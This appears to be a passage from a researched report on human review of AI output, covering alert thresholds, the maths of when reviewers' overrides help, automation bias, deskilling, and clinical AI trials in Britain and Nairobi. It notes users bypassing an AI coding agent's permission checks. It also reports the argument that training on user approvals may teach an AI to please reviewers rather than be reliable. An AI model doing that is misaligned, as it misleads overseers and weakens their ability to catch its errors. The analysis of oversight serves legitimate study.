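Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point either bypassed the permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. An organisation that relies on programmers to approve each command may therefore be reviewing much less than its policy suggests.

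The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests.

### Remedies and what they give up

An organisation can raise a detector's threshold to send fewer alerts. Suppose the detector in the earlier example then flags 60% of real problems instead of 90%, and wrongly flags 1% of other cases instead of 5%. Staff would receive about 18 alerts for each true one instead of 56. If they responded to 40% of alerts before and respond to 80% now, the share of real problems that gets a response rises from 36% to 48%. But 40% of real problems now raise no alert, up from 10%, and the change does harm if staff respond to fewer than 60% of alerts. The organisation should measure the response rate before and after the change, because fewer alerts may not make staff more attentive.

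Hospitals can also suppress repeated alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues recommend doing so and simulated blocking further alerts for eight hours. A nurse who wrongly dismisses the first alert would get no reminder during that time. In three of the four health systems, the median time from the first alert to the onset of sepsis was under eight hours, so the next alert would often come too late. A shorter block, or one that ends when the patient's score rises sharply, would reduce this risk but produce more alerts.

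Grouping requests reduces the time lost to interruptions. If the programmer answers her 20 requests in four groups of five, she has to recall the agent's work and return to her own only four times. Her total time falls from an hour a day to 16 minutes, or to 28 if the five requests in each group come from five different agents. But if she answers a group every two hours, a request waits an hour on average, and an agent that cannot continue without an answer sits idle. She may also approve all five requests in a group at a glance, so grouping does not necessarily improve her review.

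Reviewing a plan instead of every command requires fewer decisions, and each decision covers more of what the programmer cares about. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but it does not show that they catch dangerous ones, because a programmer may reject a safe plan if she prefers a different approach. Anthropic did not report a test with planted dangerous plans. A plan also leaves out details that the agent decides later, so a programmer might approve "remove the old test data" and the agent might then delete the wrong folder. Plan review therefore works best together with separate approval for the few irreversible actions.

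There is good evidence that breaks help people who watch for brief signals. Mackworth found that volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely avoided the decline in performance. It is less clear whether breaks also help people who approve commands or check claims, and Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

Breaks also reduce capacity. If the insurer's reviewers rest for ten minutes in every hour, they can do 400 checks a day instead of 480. The 80 claims they no longer check each have about a 10% chance of containing an error, so about eight errors go unchecked. To catch as many errors as before, the reviewers must raise their catch rate on the remaining claims from 80% to just over 87%. Rotating between claims and letters avoids the idle time, but reviewers need a few minutes to get back into the work after every change of task. When a long investigation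 changes hands, the next person also has to learn what the last one knew.

The prevalence effect has proved harder to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including slowing responses and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was giving people short bursts of searching with common targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. Seeding the normal workload with cases whose answers are known applies a similar idea, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Telling people falsely that they have missed targets can make them search more liberally, but an employer who did this would lose workers' trust once they found out.

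Automated first checks can remove the largest number of needless alerts. Suppose a second program examines the 509 alerts from the 10,000 cases above and discards 450 of the 500 false ones and one of the nine true ones. Staff then receive 58 alerts, of which eight are true, or about one in seven. Making true alerts less rare should also weaken the prevalence effect. But the number of real problems that never reach a person doubles from one to two. The tradeoff is worthwhile if staff previously overlooked more than one of the nine true alerts and now attend to nearly all eight.

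These figures depend on the quality of the first check, for which there is little field evidence. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset tested a system in real operations. They also found gaps in how well such systems withstand attackers or transfer to another organisation. A program that learns from past dismissals can also learn analysts' mistakes, and will then automatically discard the same kinds of true alert that tired analysts dismissed. Neely recommends that a different system carry out the second check, and that a short list of actions always require a person's approval. A different system is less likely to miss what the first one missed, but it may still do so if the two were trained on similar data.

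## How reviewers use the machine's answer

Even a rested reviewer with enough time has to decide whether to believe the machine, and her changes can make its answers less accurate overall. Suppose a model is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, and the reviewer keeps 95% of the right answers and corrects 40% of the wrong ones. She corrects 40 errors but changes 45 right answers to wrong ones, so the final answers are right 89.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the model alone.

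### When review lowers accuracy

Let a be the model's accuracy, k the reviewer's catch rate and w the share of right answers that she wrongly overrides. If there are only two possible answers, the accuracy of the pair is

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)k

This is higher than a only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, which means (1 − a)k > aw. The break-even condition is therefore

w < k(1 − a)/a

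The reviewer above could afford to override 0.4 × 0.1/0.9 = 4.4% of the right answers, but she overrides 5%. A better model leaves her less room for mistakes:

| Model's accuracy | Limit on w if she catches 40% of errors | Limit on w if she catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| 95% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

In the insurer's queue, one recommendation in five is wrong, so reviewers who correct 80% of the errors can change up to 20% of the correct recommendations to wrong ones before accuracy falls. Among the claims below the escalation threshold, only 1.2% of recommendations are wrong, so the same reviewers can change only about 1% of the correct ones before accuracy falls. Reviewing every claim could therefore add errors as well as cost $40,000 a day.

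The condition counts all errors equally. If a missed tumour is twenty times as harmful as a needless scan, a doctor who corrects a few missed tumours and orders many needless scans can lower accuracy and still reduce harm.

A reviewer may also be worth having in case the model breaks down. If a fault cut its accuracy from 90% to 60% and she behaved as before, the pair would be right 73% of the time. She would add 13 points to accuracy on faulty days and subtract half a point on normal days, so she would raise average accuracy if the model were faulty on more than about one day in 27. This assumes that she still corrects 40% of the errors when there are four times as many.

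Many researchers set a harder test: whether the pair beats both the machine alone and the person alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove what this requires if the reviewer never rejects an answer that she and the machine both reached. When they disagree, her final answer must be right more often than wrong, both in the cases where she keeps her own answer and in those where she switches to the machine's.

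### What experiments find on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better by 0.23. The second comparison varied with the task and with who was stronger:

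| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

One team in the review ran the same experiment on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review helps least on tasks the machine does much better than the reviewer, where an organisation has most reason to use it.

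These experiments mostly used older AI, and the average loss varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their earlier review for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself.

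AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied so much between experiments that neither average can predict the outcome in a particular workplace. But according to both reviews, a study that compares assisted people only with unassisted people can report a success even when the machine alone would have done better.

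### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%.

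These figures overstate the damage from wrong advice, because correct advice probably raised the 80% figure. The fair comparison is with the same radiologists reading the same images unaided.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI breaks down. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. But its accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0% in the next three. Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before giving theirs. The other half first answered unaided, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

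In the first block, the physicians' final answers were 81% correct, below the AI's 90%. In the second and third blocks they did better than the failing AI, but from the second block onwards they did worse than physicians working unaided. In the last block, every AI answer was wrong, and the physicians using the AI caught 58% of these errors, compared with the 50% that tossing a coin would have caught.

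Answering first did not help. In the last block, physicians who had answered first got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for the others. Their unaided first answers were no less accurate than before, so they must have switched from right answers to the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in those first answers had also dropped, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Only six of the 48 physicians said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

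The experiment was harder than clinical practice in some ways and easier in others. Eighteen participants were final-year medical students, and nobody had a patient to examine or a medical history to read. In the last block, Schlicker and colleagues also mismatched the sound and picture of each heartbeat, so they cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the AI's errors. A real fault might be subtler than an AI that is always wrong, and clinicians in a busy clinic would have less time to notice it.

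Physicians may fail to correct a machine even when they see the outcome of every case. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed 223 physicians in two experiments a series of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels meant nothing, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups:

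| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered if treated | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered if untreated | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for the "highly sensitive" | 70 out of 100 | 68 |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for the "barely sensitive" | 51 | 47 |
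| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the second experiment, the physicians believed the labels and credited a useless drug with curing people. The average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and about 70% of each group recovered. These results make a strong effect unlikely but don't rule out a weak one. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients, so some physicians may have based their ratings on that rate without comparing it with the rate among untreated patients.

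Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and may have assumed that someone had validated the AI, as is normal in a hospital. They also took part online and self-reported their profession. The ratings are harder to excuse than the treatment decisions, since the physicians had seen the outcomes by then.

Warnings may not be enough to prevent overreliance. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even when they had been told the system was unreliable.

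Reviewers may also follow a machine because it protects them from blame. Albright studied US bail decisions, some made with an algorithmic recommendation and some without. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that recommendations changed decisions even when the underlying risk predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice has less to fear if the release goes wrong. An insurer would give its reviewers the same incentive if it investigated them whenever they overrode the machine but never when they accepted its answer.

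### Rejecting right answers

Reviewers also lose accuracy when they trust the machine too little, and some of the best field evidence concerns this error. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large US city who saw a risk score and a recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant awaiting trial. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

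A strict judge will see fewer missed court dates and new arrests than a lenient one because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but cases reached judges almost at random, so they used the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to help estimate it.

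The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so banning all overrides would have blocked some useful ones.

Better and worse judges had similar experience and politics, although the better ones were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, which the algorithm did not consider, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. An organisation could hardly pick its best reviewers from their CVs, so it would have to measure how accurate their overrides are.

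Radiologists can take a good AI's predictions into account without becoming more accurate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. They were more accurate on average when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

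The AI's predictions shifted the radiologists' opinions, but Agarwal and colleagues find that the radiologists made two mistakes in using them. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own view, which by itself would only reduce the AI's benefit. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

People can do worse with the AI than without it if they count the same evidence twice. For example, a radiologist might see a faint shadow and put the chance of pneumonia at 50%, and the AI might report pneumonia because of the same shadow. If she treats the report as new evidence that quadruples the odds, she raises her estimate to 80%, when she should hardly change it.

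The study treated the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct answer, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and radiologists might give more or less weight to a current system.

The clinical data that Campagner and colleagues analysed contain both kinds of error. In each of their seven data sets, doctors answered alone, saw the AI's answer and then decided. The pairs beat both the doctors and the AI in three of the seven. The counts for three data sets give these results:

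| | Knee scans | Bleeding in endoscopy videos | Colorectal lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 76% right | 73% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 83% | 73% |
| Together | 77% | 78% | 80% |
| Wrong AI answers corrected | 66% | 49% | 42% |
| Right AI answers overridden | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Break-even limit on overriding right answers | 16% | 10% | 16% |

The doctors who assessed colorectal lesions caught the smallest share of the AI's errors, yet they improved on the AI the most because they rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. Ranking the three groups by catch rate alone would put them in the wrong order.

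Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts from the knee study suggest that doctors lost accuracy by overriding the AI too often. Doctors whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer in only 46 of 284 cases. The AI was simulated in the knee and bleeding studies and real in the colorectal one, which may also have affected how doctors treated it.

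Some reviewers do override the right cases. Chouldechova and her co-authors (2022) studied a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where a technical fault made the screening tool show some workers wrong risk scores. The workers' decisions followed the tool more closely after it was introduced, but workers were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong. They could draw on other information about each family, much as the better judges did.

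### Explanations, displayed confidence and answering first

Developers often add explanations so that reviewers can judge whether the machine's reasoning makes sense. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 one linked them to larger gains over people working alone. These results may be compatible, because an explanation can raise people's accuracy simply by persuading them to follow a strong AI system more often, even if it does not help them notice its errors.

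*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the 74 papers in the 2024 review and suggests that explanations help mainly when people learn the right answer afterwards. With both explanations and this feedback, human–AI pairs did better than the stronger of the human or the AI alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the uncertainty range includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31. A typical experiment had 30 cases and no feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when an explanation was misleading.

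None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the results. The physicians Vinas and colleagues tested learned the outcome of every case and still believed a worthless label. But one patient's recovery is weak evidence that a drug works when many untreated patients recover too. Feedback probably helps more when each case has a definite right answer. The insurer often learns that answer months later, which is one reason to add seeded cases and tell reviewers immediately how they did on them.

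The 2024 review found no significant benefit from showing reviewers the machine's confidence either, although this should help them decide when to rely on it. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists the AI's predictions as probabilities. The radiologists' accuracy improved when the AI was highly confident and fell when it was uncertain. They conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information properly, either the radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone.

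This is awkward for a system that escalates uncertain cases. The insurer sends reviewers the claims with the highest estimated risk of error, where an uncertain recommendation may do the most harm. It could hide the recommendation on these claims and let the reviewer decide from the documents. That takes longer, and nobody knows whether claims reviewers make the same mistake as radiologists, so the insurer would need to test hiding the recommendation on some claims first.

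Asking reviewers to answer before they see the machine's answer is meant to keep them from anchoring on it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for people who supervise AI agents. But it did not help the physicians who listened to heart sounds, and doctors in the knee study, who also answered first, stuck to their own mistakes. Committing to an answer first may make reviewers less likely to anchor on the machine's answer but more likely to stick to their own mistakes, depending on how confident they are and how much they trust the machine.

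Asking reviewers for a first answer also takes time. If it lengthens the insurer's checks from six minutes to eight, the team can do 360 a day instead of 480. The 120 claims it no longer checks contain about 12 errors, and reviewers would have to raise their catch rate on the rest from 80% to 91% to make up for them. The insurer could instead ask for a first answer on only a small sample of claims, which would take less time. Once it learns the true answers, it could see how often its reviewers abandon their own right answer and how often they reject a right one from the machine.

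### Loss of skill over time

Reviewers who rely on a machine for months may become worse at doing the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during an examination of the bowel. The researchers looked at examinations done without the AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

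The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The centres also did many more examinations after the change, 1,382 in total including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill learned over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the highlight, a habit they might drop after a few weeks without the AI.

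Even a modest loss would matter when a reviewer's job is to catch errors. If the insurer's reviewers caught 60% of errors instead of 80%, about 19 more would get through each day, costing $3,840. The insurer might not notice, because the reviewers would still agree with most recommendations and process claims as quickly as before.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over routine work and leaves operators to step in when it fails. They then get little practice, and the cases that reach them are the unusual ones that need the most skill.

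Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand over demanding work, they say, stop gathering evidence and weighing alternatives, and so lose the ability to judge the result. Newcomers may never develop that ability. Developers may then train the next version of the agent on users' approvals. If tired or unpractised reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward that style, and the next version's errors will be harder to spot.

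Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to assess, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can learn to supervise them. Adaptation also requires people to discover their mistakes, and a programmer who approves a flawed change may not learn of the flaw for months.

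Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who argue that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that reviewers need the skills that are declining to use an explanation. Better tools also do nothing about long shifts or productivity targets.

A more fundamental objection is that reliable AI will make human review unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has shown such reliability, and that training a system on users' preferences may teach it to please them instead of making it reliable. The objection has some force in routine work because, under the break-even condition, a reviewer of a 99% accurate model has to be almost perfect to improve on it. But an organisation can rely on that accuracy figure only if someone who can recognise errors has measured it recently.

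The evidence for the full cycle is the weakest part of their argument. They draw on research into separate steps, including people's own reports of losing concentration and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. They present the training loop as a possibility but do not show it happening in a deployed system.

Their main remedy for lost skill is regular practice without the AI, which takes little enough of reviewers' time that teams could adopt it before the question is settled. If the insurer hid the recommendation on a random tenth of reviewed claims and each of these took nine minutes instead of six, the team could do 457 checks a day instead of 480. As the true answers came in, the team could also use the roughly 46 unaided decisions a day to check whether reviewers could still do the job without the model.

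## Fitting review into existing work

The radiologists and physicians in the previous section at least saw the machine's answer. In a busy workplace people may never see it, because the tool takes too many extra steps to use or its answer arrives after they have acted.

### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

The TRICORDER trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, tested an AI-enabled stethoscope in British general practice. Its software checks a 15-second recording for signs of heart failure, valve disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that the researchers randomly assigned 96 practices with 701,933 patients to receive the stethoscopes and training, and 109 practices with 851,242 patients to continue with usual care.

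Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that, over 12 months, doctors diagnosed heart failure in 1,342 patients in the first group and 1,984 in the second. The second group was larger, so the counts are not directly comparable. Dividing each count by the number of patients in its group gives a ratio of 0.82 between the first group's rate and the second's, but the trial's own statistical analysis put the ratio at 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.02. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and even the top of the interval is only 2% above that.

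The researchers also compared patients examined with the AI stethoscope to similar patients in the usual-care practices. Doctors detected heart failure 2.33 times, atrial fibrillation 3.45 times and valve disease 1.92 times as often in the examined patients. These were the results that reached the news in August 2025, after a conference presentation. *Waiting for the details* (2026), a StatsChat post by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, explains why they are weaker evidence than the comparison between whole groups of practices.

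The trial protocol *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* randomly assigned the stethoscopes to practices but let doctors choose which patients to examine with them. Doctors are more likely to use the device on breathless patients, who are also more likely to have heart failure. Suppose that 4% of breathless patients and 0.5% of other patients are diagnosed with heart failure within a year, with or without the device. If 40% of the examined patients are breathless, but only 10% of the comparison patients, the diagnosis rates are 1.9% and 0.85%. The device would appear to have more than doubled detection even though it had no effect.

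The researchers matched patients on their medical records to reduce this problem, but a record may not mention that the patient was breathless that morning. They could also trace only about half of the examined patients in the data.

The device may still have had a real benefit that the trial missed because doctors seldom used it. They carried out nearly 13,000 examinations with it, or about one for every 54 patients. If the examined patients had only an average risk, usual care would have found heart failure in about 30 of them. Finding 70 instead would have raised the group's total by 3%, too little for the trial to detect. But doctors probably examined people at higher risk. If that risk was four times the average, the same proportional improvement would have raised the total by more than 10%, which the randomised comparison makes unlikely. The device may therefore help the patients examined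 with it, but perhaps by less than the second comparison suggests.

Pillay reports in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that nearly 40% of the practices had stopped using the device by the twelfth month, and that five practices made 34% of all recordings. Doctors told the researchers that the device added steps to an appointment and linked poorly to patients' electronic records. Doctors had to enter the results by hand. Asked what would make them use the device more, they ranked a link to the patient record above payment.

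Pillay contrasts this with EAGLE, an American trial in which software read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and put an alert in the patient's record. Nobody had to use another device, uptake was nearly complete, and detection rose. The trials also differed in technology and health system, so the contrast is consistent with Pillay's argument about integration but does not prove it.

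### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, had to rebuild its AI Consult tool because of how clinicians used it. The tool uses a language model to check the records that clinicians write during a visit. When it raises an alert, the clinician has to judge its advice. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship.

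In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they did so in about 60% of visits and often left correct advice unused. Penda audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. But *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues), which reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, finding no harmful advice in 100 cases would have been almost impossible, so the two sets of reviewers probably judged harm differently.

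The second version runs by itself. Whenever the clinician finishes part of the record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves to the next part, the software checks what she has written so far. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Independent physicians later rated a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the advice, and found these error rates in treatment plans:

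| Final colour | What the clinician sees | Treatment plans with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | 34% |
| Yellow | A bell that she may open | 54% |
| Red | A pop-up that she must acknowledge before going on | 68% |

The colours put the plans in a sensible order, but physicians judged one in three of the plans with a green tick to be unsound. Their judgments were also uncertain, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance about whether it contained an error.

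Penda's staff changed many details after watching clinicians work. At first the software showed nothing when it had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Adding a green tick ended this wait. Acknowledging one red alert could trigger a new check of an unfinished note, which produced another red alert. Penda stopped this loop and made the software more lenient about missing details of a patient's history, to avoid alert fatigue. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its answers slowed down, so engineers had to bring the average wait below three seconds.

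From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. For the other half, it ran in shadow mode, checking their work but showing them nothing. Managers tracked the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was still red. In the first weeks, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing little.

Penda then began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and managers told each clinician how often she left a visit in red and how she compared with her peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in errors, compared with clinicians who did not have the tool, also changed:

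| Type of error | First month | After active deployment began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not statistically significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not statistically significant) | 13% |

Korom and colleagues credit the campaign with much of the improvement. But engineers were fixing the software during the first month, and clinicians were still getting used to it. No group received the improved tool without the campaign, so the study cannot separate these causes.

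The physicians also judged the written record without seeing the patient. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may be better writing rather than better care. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which would add about an hour and 40 minutes to a day of 30 patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI, which made the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

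In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested for an effect on patients. They analysed 9,347 patients treated by 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

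The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says treatment failures are so rare that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

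The trial did find that notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were rated higher in the AI group. Unlike in the earlier study, nobody received extra encouragement to use the tool. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Showing clinicians good advice on the right screen at the right moment was evidently not enough to get them to use it. When experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, they judged 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28%.

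### Designing the hand-off

A hand-off is the point at which the machine passes a case to a person. It has to come late enough for the machine to have something to check and early enough for the person to change the decision. Penda first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and it was awkward to change them. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to write notes during the visit. Likewise, a reviewer at the insurer should see the car door claim before anyone tells the customer that it will be paid.

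The reviewer also needs to know why the case has reached her. If the system shows only "Risk of error 3%", she has to search the whole file, but she knows where to start if it shows "the invoice lists two doors and the photographs show one". In the earlier example, reviewers spent two of the ten minutes per check looking up the customer's previous claims. If the system attached those claims, the six reviewers could do 360 checks a day instead of 288.

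But a summary that contains only what the model used gives her little chance to notice what the model missed. The child maltreatment hotline workers in the previous section could resist wrong scores partly because they had other information about the family. In some of the patient safety reports that Korom and colleagues examined, AI Consult could not have helped because the clinician had never typed in the crucial detail. A hand-off should therefore include the original documents and a list of what the model had no access to.

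### Storing and resuming a paused case

While a case waits for a person, the system has to store the documents, the recommendation, the version of the model that produced it, the exact action awaiting approval and the steps already taken. All of this has to survive a restart.

Suppose the insurer pauses the $1,400 car door claim on Monday. On Tuesday the garage sends a new invoice for $1,900, and on Wednesday a reviewer who has read only the first invoice clicks "approve". The system will pay $1,900 if it stored the approval as permission to pay this claim. If it stored permission to pay $1,400 on Monday's invoice, it will detect the change and request a new approval. Similarly, the remotely assisted cars described earlier check their surroundings again after an assistant has answered.

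Resuming a paused program can also repeat work. In LangGraph, a software library for building AI agents, a resumed program reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, according to its documentation. If that step sends the customer a letter and then asks for approval, she receives a second letter when the reviewer answers. Programmers can avoid this by putting the request for approval before any action with outside effects. They can also give each payment a unique reference number, so that the bank's system rejects a second payment with the same number.

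A paused case also needs a time limit. If the reviewer goes on holiday without answering, the case should move to a deputy. Treating silence as approval would turn what Baum and Laux call a gate into a switch, perhaps without anyone deciding to.

### Who is asked, and what happens after disagreement

The formulas for escalation assume that an organisation knows who should receive a case, but in practice this may be unsettled. Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, studied diaries that two engineers kept while building a customer-support chatbot, and interviewed eight AI experts. They found that authority over decisions shifted with people's expertise, the task and their confidence in the output, and often went beyond formal job roles.

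The chatbot's first prototype drew its answers from the company's manuals, but these often differed from how support staff actually solved problems. The team rebuilt it around procedures written by people and gave support staff a web page where they could update topics and record questions the chatbot had failed to answer, without going through an engineer.

The body of evidence is small. The engineers were describing their own project, and the researchers found the interviewees through their own networks. Informal negotiation may suit a small team that builds one chatbot, but it would not work for 480 claims a day. The insurer has to write down which claims go to a general reviewer, which go to someone who understands car repairs, and who takes over when that person is away. Suksakul and colleagues find that existing engineering guides rarely specify such details, including who may override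 an output and on what evidence.

The insurer must also decide what happens after a reviewer overrides a recommendation. At Penda, the clinician's decision stands and the software records that the last check was red. Another organisation might send each disagreement to a second person. Suppose the insurer's reviewers correct 80% of the 96 wrong recommendations in their queue and wrongly override 5% of the 384 right ones. They would make about 96 overrides a day, of which 19 would be mistakes. Having a second person spend six minutes checking each override would take a fifth of the team's time.

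Rechecking only overrides would also encourage reviewers to agree with the machine, and nobody would recheck the roughly 19 wrong recommendations they accept each day. It would be fairer to send a random sample of all decisions to a second reviewer who does not know what the first one decided. The insurer would recheck fewer overrides but would learn about both wrong overrides and wrong acceptances.

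### Authority and time

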